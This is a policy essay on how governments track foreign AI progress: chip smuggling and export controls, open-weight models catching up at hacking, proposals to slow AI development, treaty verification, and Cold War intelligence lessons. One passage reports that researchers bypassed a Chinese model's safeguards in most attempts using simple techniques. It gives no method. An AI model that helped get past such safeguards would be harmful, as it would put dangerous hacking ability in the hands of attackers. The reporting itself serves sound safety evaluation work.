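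On the public record, the agencies seem to have failed at analysis, or at getting a warning to senior officials and persuading them that it mattered. Collection did not fail on that record, because the best evidence was free to download. The agencies' own reports are secret, so analysts may have warned of DeepSeek in reports that no senior official read.

The Cipher Brief argues that American intelligence agencies failed to track DeepSeek because they spend most of their effort on traditional threats and because their analysts must clear bureaucratic hurdles before talking to American technology companies. The rules treat such conversations as collecting foreign intelligence. The article recommends loosening those rules and having the National Intelligence Council regularly assess the most important technologies. Loosening the rules addresses the failure more directly, since people in the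 industry were among the few who had been watching DeepSeek.

Testing R1 promptly would also have helped officials avoid either ignoring or overrating it. CAISI later found that R1 correctly answered 88% of the questions in a broad test of knowledge but fixed only 25% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified and solved 17% of a set of hacking challenges. Officials with a report like that in January 2025 would have known that R1 was very good at answering questions but not yet much use to hackers.

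### The Five Eyes warning

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint warning that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months rather than years away, according to Axios. Officials told Axios that China and Japan had caught up faster than the agencies had expected.

The Japanese example, Fugu Ultra, is weaker than it sounds because it depends on models from American developers, who could cut off its access. Fugu Ultra is a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that passes each task to one of several publicly available models. Sakana says it can match Mythos this way.

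In China's case, UK AISI's measurements indicate roughly how large the surprise was. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months at hacking, but by mid-2026 the gap had narrowed to four to seven months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. An agency that assumed the old gap would have expected an open-weight equivalent between October 2026 and February 2027, rather than between August and November 2026, as the new gap implied.

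Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. In Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) consider it the first of the models they had been expecting since Mythos Preview. They got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but two government bodies also found the model unusually capable. CAISI rated it the best open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

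Scores on ExploitBench show how fast the change was.

| Model | Announced | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 21% to 24% | CAISI, UK AISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | CAISI, UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |

The last score comes from the developer and may not be quite comparable with the others. Barry's index covers more kinds of hacking. It puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview. So GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits but probably not at hacking in general.

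The warning was still right about the timing. Within two months, anyone could download a model that built advanced exploits and seldom refused. That does not show that such a model could cripple a government. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, but that network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The agencies did better than in the DeepSeek case, publishing a warning before the event. Their task was also easier because several governments were by then regularly measuring the gap.

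### Who does this work

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and NIST's most recent notices call it CAISSI. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan assigned it to evaluate foreign AI systems. Under the plan, CAISI is to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and to assess how capable those models are, how widely they are used, and the state of international competition. This is why its first DeepSeek report covered so much besides capability.

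In a separate item on models that nobody can download, the plan asks the intelligence agencies to work with CAISI, the Department of Energy and White House staff to collect and share information on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. CAISI's role matters because a spy may not be able to tell from a description whether a secret model is impressive, but someone who has tested dozens of models probably can. There is no public information on how well this arrangement works.

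UK AISI, a research body inside the British government, tests both American and Chinese AI models and has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. The UK government describes its purpose as understanding AI systems while they are still developing. Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of a government agency for information technology.

Smaller countries can do some of this themselves. UK AISI estimates that one attempt by GLM-5.2 at the simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 at Z.ai's listed prices. Building the network and hiring people who can interpret the results cost far more, but governments can share that expense, as Britain and the United States did for Kimi K3.

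## Using the estimates in policy decisions

A government that has to choose between two policies seldom needs an exact number. It can often use a very rough estimate, provided that the decision would be the same anywhere within the interval. The test has four steps:

1. Name the decision and the alternatives.
2. Find the threshold, the value at which a different choice becomes better.
3. Check whether the threshold lies inside the interval.
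4. If it lies outside, decide now. If it lies inside, look for better information or choose a policy that works tolerably at both ends.

Officials should set the threshold before they see the estimate, because afterwards they could too easily choose one that suits the policy they already prefer.

### Testing the smuggling estimate

Epoch AI's two simulations gave a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e smuggled into China through 2025. Chinese companies held about 1.1 million more that were not smuggled. The total is 1.4 to 2.7 million, or roughly 7% to 13% of the 20 million sold worldwide.

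One decision might depend on whether China has overtaken the United States in compute. The estimates imply that it has not, even if smuggling was well above the top of the interval. The United States had about 72% of the world total, or 14.4 million H100e. Even if every smuggled chip came out of the American total, which narrows the gap from both sides, smugglers would have needed to take 6.65 million H100e to close it, four times the top of the interval. Adding the highest estimate of chips rented abroad, 1.8 million, brings China's share only to about 22%.

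The same interval is much less useful for judging how well the United States enforces its export controls. At the low end, smuggled chips made up 21% of what Chinese companies held, and smugglers supplied fewer H100e than Nvidia sold legally. At the high end, smuggled chips made up 59%, and smugglers supplied four times as many H100e as Nvidia. An official could reasonably conclude from the low estimate that enforcement is leaky, or from the high estimate that it has failed.

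Some enforcement decisions are easy all the same. Suppose a government thinks it worth $2,000 to keep one H100e out of China, and that a measure would stop a fifth of all smuggling. The measure pays for itself if:

**smuggled H100e × 0.2 × $2,000 > cost of the measure**

Landmark servers for locating chips would cost $25 million over two years at the highest estimate. At that cost, the threshold is 62,500 smuggled H100e, far below the interval, so the government should buy the servers. A $200 million expansion of inspections has a threshold of 500,000, which lies inside the interval, so the estimate isn't precise enough to decide whether to approve it. Both assumed values are invented, and different values could change the decision. For example, a government that would pay $10,000 per H100e should approve the inspections too.

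Some politicians think any flow of advanced chips to China, however small, justifies action. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Senator Tim Scott as saying that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." Anyone who holds that view needs evidence that smuggling is happening, but doesn't need an estimate of how much.

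There is also a one-in-ten chance that the true value lies outside the interval. This matters a great deal for a decision that could start a war, but little for buying servers, which a government can switch off again.

### Whether to sell H200s to China

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues against the sales as follows:

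- Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's when he wrote. On the companies' own published plans, it would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027.
- Huawei can't make up for this with numbers. Even if it made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its output would be about 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's.
- Imports would therefore make a big difference. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029.

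McGuire thought 800,000 Huawei chips was an aggressive assumption for 2025, at twice the highest public estimates. Epoch AI later estimated about the same number, though its total includes weaker chips. Its 2026 estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between McGuire's median and high cases. McGuire's conclusion about Huawei still holds, because Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's on any of these figures.

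The argument for selling chips to China is that a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia keeps writing software for Nvidia's chips, and its money does not go to Huawei. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. In April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang also wants Americans to get the best chips first, and more of them than any other country. Selling China three million H200s would have been consistent with that, since McGuire estimates that they equal about 9% of Nvidia's output of computing power for the year.

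Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Kimi K3 gives this argument some support, because it probably took little compute to train. Anthropic disagrees, arguing that looser controls would let China compete close to the frontier by 2028. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the controls. Selling 3 million H200s at about $25,600 each would have brought Nvidia $77 billion in revenue, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would have used them.

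#### What happened to the sales

Shipments never came near 3 million chips. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, AsiaOne reports. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The ten buyers together could therefore have bought at most 1 million. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Several large internet companies later got about 10,000 chips each, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

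The Chinese government was a large part of the reason. McGuire had judged that when China earlier refused to import the weaker H20, it was almost certainly negotiating for something better. But China kept restricting imports after the United States offered a chip with six times the H20's processing power. It may be holding out for Blackwells, but protecting Huawei's market seems at least as good an explanation. If that explanation is right, the United States has less control over China's chip supply than either side of the dispute assumed.

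#### Which disputed facts monitoring could settle

| Disputed fact | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| How many chips Huawei can make without foreign parts | Chips taken apart in a laboratory, memory output, equipment sales |
| Whether H200s would replace Huawei's chips or add to them | Chinese server tenders before and after deliveries |
| Where the H200s kept outside the mainland are, and whether they are running | Location checks and data center records |
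| Who uses them | License conditions and customer lists, but only in part |

McGuire suspects that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910B and 910C chips, and that TSMC made nearly all of them. This is numerically possible, since he says TSMC made nearly 3 million dies and, by Epoch AI's count, Huawei's output through the end of 2025 contained about 1.5 million. If he is right, Huawei's past production is a poor guide to what it can produce without TSMC, and each imported chip matters more to China. A laboratory could test whether SMIC or TSMC made the dies by examining a sample of recent Ascend chips.

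The second row of the table probably matters most. If Chinese companies would buy H200s in place of Huawei's Ascend chips, selling H200s would do the United States little harm and would hurt Huawei. If they want every chip they can get, the H200s would add to China's total supply. Chinese developers complain about shortages, which suggests that most of the H200s would add to the supply, at least for now.

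Two officials with the same chip count could still vote differently, because monitoring cannot establish how valuable it is to keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software or how much revenue would justify a shorter American lead.

### How fast to develop AI at home

On November 30, 2026, the heads of two American developers published proposals for limiting the pace of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a law with five elements, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. He considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, so his argument depends on how far behind those states are.

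Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls the delay substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The decision test works well here, with the lead as the uncertain quantity and the length of the delay as the threshold. Most of the published estimates put the lead at 4 to 9 months. The delays in the table are median forecasts by the AI Futures Project, from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). During a waiting period, a developer may not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones.

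| Measure | Forecast delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

Anthropic is experimenting with the 14-day period, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law. The first two measures would leave the United States ahead for any lead in the interval. The longer waiting period could shorten the lead by five months, which is more than the lowest estimate of it, so a better estimate would be useful for that decision. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. Every estimate of the lead is far shorter than that, so he wants a deal with China. He would pause AI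 research first to show that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

These comparisons probably overstate how much of the American lead would be lost by slowing down. A Chinese developer that learns from the answers of American models has less to learn from when new models come out later. Anthropic also wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its model weights and improve alignment. A rival who stole the weights could erase the whole lead in a day, so time spent on security may preserve more of the lead than it loses. However, if China has a secret project, the comparisons could understate the loss, because the published gap leaves such a project out.

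Evidence about a rival supports slowing down if it shows that the lead over that rival is longer than the delay, or that the rival is also slowing down. A large shift of Chinese chips from serving users to training would be evidence against slowing down, as would a model that performed far better than its known compute could explain. Even then, a government could guard model weights, stop distillation or tighten chip controls instead of speeding up. Amodei makes a similar argument and backs three export control bills, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

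Even if Amodei and Lifland agreed on the exact length of the American lead, they could still disagree about what to do, because monitoring China will not resolve their disagreement about AI safety. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, while Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

#### OpenAI's yardstick

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they do not say where the first limit should be, who would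 check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

The main difficulty for a foreign government would be checking a model's perplexity. Anyone can measure it if the model's weights are public, preferably on text that the developer has never seen. A closed model's developer would have to report the figure or let someone else measure it. The proposal might let the US government compare Kimi K3 with American models, but it would not reveal what Moonshot had trained since.

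### Which treaties a government could verify

In 1988 the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze gave a standard for verifying treaties that resembles the decision test. Under it, the United States had to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit, but did not have to catch every violation.

Earlier negotiators met that standard by limiting things that satellites could count. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in 1972, relied only on national technical means, such as satellites. It capped missile launchers on land and in submarines but not warheads, which nobody could count from space. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its launchers. Countries that wanted an AI treaty without inspections would similarly have to limit things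 they could count from outside.

| Treaty limit | What a government could verify alone | What it would need access for |
|---|---|---|
| No data center above 300 megawatts | Most of it, from satellite images | Underground sites and unfamiliar cooling |
| A cap on a country's AI chips | Only a wide range | The number and type of chips at each site |
| A cap on the compute of one training run | Almost nothing | Logs, or hardware that records what the chips have run |
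| A waiting period before using a new model for AI research | Nothing | Evaluators inside the developer |

The first limit might not be very useful. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide up to 560,000 H100e. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate, those chips could match GPT-6 Astra's training compute in about 25 days. If a treaty aims to prevent a run of that size, satellites alone do not meet Nitze's standard. They might meet it if the treaty only aims to prevent runs fifty times larger, which would take the same chips more than three years.

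Within the United States, evaluators placed inside AI companies could monitor development closely. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes such evaluators as the key step in verifying any promise about the pace of development, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The essay makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last step and warns that verifying their compliance will be difficult. Beijing would suspect an American evaluator inside DeepSeek of spying, as Washington would a Chinese evaluator inside Anthropic. The United States and Russia tolerated similar suspicions under New START because the inspections were mutual.

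China also has to want the treaty. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a treaty that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development. That threat works only while China needs foreign supplies, such as memory and chipmaking equipment. Estimates of how much Huawei still depends on foreign suppliers would therefore show how long the threat will remain effective.

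Some preparation can start before anyone agrees on limits. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the existing US-China talks on AI to prepare verification measures. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A government that sees something odd at a Chinese site could use a hotline to ask about it, though it would need other means to verify the answer.

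### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher use of monitoring in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligent AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as bombing data centers. The threat of sabotage should deter every state from trying. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

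The threat depends on rivals seeing the project in time. Jason Ross Arnold objected in the magazine AI Frontiers in 2025 that superintelligence deterrence "has an observability problem." Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made a related criticism the same year in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. No event as unmistakable as a missile launch marks the moment when an AI project becomes dangerous.

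The evidence on monitoring mostly supports the critics. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials even though its predecessor was free to download. A project that warranted sabotage would be harder to detect because it would not publish its models. A rival can find the largest data centers but cannot tell from outside whether the chips are training a superintelligence or serving customers.

False alarms are at least as worrying. Suppose an agency sees a 10% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, then receives a warning sign that would appear 80% of the time if the rival were close and 20% if not. The chance rises to 31%. A government that bombed the rival's data center on that evidence would be wrong more than two times out of three.

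Defenders of the idea can reply that sabotage can be more or less severe. A state needs less certainty to launch a cyberattack that ruins a week of training than to launch an air strike. It could also tie its threat to something visible, such as a site above a certain size. This would work better, but the threat would then concern compute rather than superintelligence, and the rival would have a reason to spread its chips over many smaller sites.

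### Two intelligence errors from the Cold War

American intelligence agencies once made an estimate of Soviet capabilities that was far too high, and another time made a forecast that was too low. Both errors offer lessons for AI.

#### The missile gap

In early 1960, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. In June 1961 they estimated that it had 50 to 100 launchers. Air Force intelligence argued for a higher number, while the Army and Navy argued for only a few. In September the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational launchers.

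The early figures for Soviet missiles were based largely on what Soviet factories could have produced, and partly on Nikita Khrushchev's boasts. Pictures from the Corona spy satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, did the most to correct them. The Soviet missile of the time was too large to move except by rail, so analysts could search for it along the railway lines.

#### The Soviet bomb

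In July 1949, US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, and the CIA repeated the mid-1953 estimate three weeks later, on September 20.

The analysts had assumed that a shortage of uranium would hold back the Soviet bomb project. They underestimated both the supply of ore and the help that Soviet scientists got from spies in the American bomb program. On September 3, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on a paper filter, and laboratories traced the dust to a Soviet bomb.

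#### How far AI resembles them

Estimating Huawei's chip output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory uses the same reasoning as the uranium estimate, and is accurate only if the analysts know the whole supply. Counting a data center's cooling equipment, like counting what factories could produce, measures only capacity, because a building with room for 100,000 chips may be half empty.

Analysts of AI are better off in one respect than analysts of Soviet missiles were in 1960, because AI chips are commercial goods and the companies that make them publish accounts, which Soviet missile factories did not. An error of a factor of 35 in an estimate of China's total chip stock therefore seems very unlikely.

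The Soviet atomic bomb is the more worrying precedent. On September 3, 1949, a US aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet test thousands of kilometers from the test site. A finished training run leaves no such debris, so if the developer keeps the model secret, other governments may not detect it.

#### What open-source analysts add

For decades, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists and elsewhere have published estimates of every country's nuclear weapons. In June 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in western China. Within weeks, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen found a second silo field near Hami. US Strategic Command said the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along.

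The public finding was still useful, because other governments, journalists and skeptics could look at the images for themselves. A government that wants to persuade an ally or accuse a rival can point to such images without exposing its own satellites or spies. The images did not show how many silos would hold missiles, just as images of Horinger do not show how many racks hold chips.

Estimates of AI development based on public sources could also help check claims from agencies and companies with something to gain. During the Cold War, the Air Force argued for the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and it was also due to receive most of the new American missiles. Nvidia and Anthropic now both make claims to Congress about Chinese AI, and members can compare those claims with a published estimate that states its assumptions.

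### Side effects of watching

Published estimates can intensify a race between countries. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the gap was not the only reason. A report that China is catching up could similarly raise AI budgets. Overestimates can also lead governments to loosen export controls. McGuire says that fear of competition from Huawei helped persuade the Trump administration to allow H200 sales to China, so exaggerated estimates of Huawei's output may have contributed to that decision.

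A government can reduce this risk by publishing the whole interval and the reasons for it. "Seven to thirteen percent of the world's compute" is harder to misuse than "China doubles its chips," but it is also less exciting, and newspapers will often print the top number anyway.

Governments and companies also learn to hide their activity when they find out how it is monitored. In 1995 American satellites photographed India preparing a nuclear test, and the US ambassador used the pictures to press Indian officials to call it off, which they did. Before the tests of May 1998, Indian engineers worked at night and put equipment back by morning, and the CIA missed the preparations. Cottier and Bye have explained how water vapor and moving fans showed which Huawei buildings were running, so an operator who wanted a building to look idle would now know what to cover.

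Keeping methods secret also makes errors harder to correct. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Prometheus project was public, so someone who knew the project could correct it. A reasonable compromise is for independent analysts to publish their methods for known sites, while governments keep secret how they search for hidden ones. Epoch AI's open database covers mostly American sites, so for now it is more useful to an analyst in Beijing, or to someone planning sabotage, than to an analyst in Washington.

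Without a chip count, officials in Washington would have to plan for the highest defensible estimate of China's stock, and officials in Beijing would have to do the same for the capabilities of American models they had never seen. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that before satellite photographs replaced guesses about Soviet missiles, "We were building things we didn't need to build." He thought the photographs alone were worth ten times what the country had spent on space.
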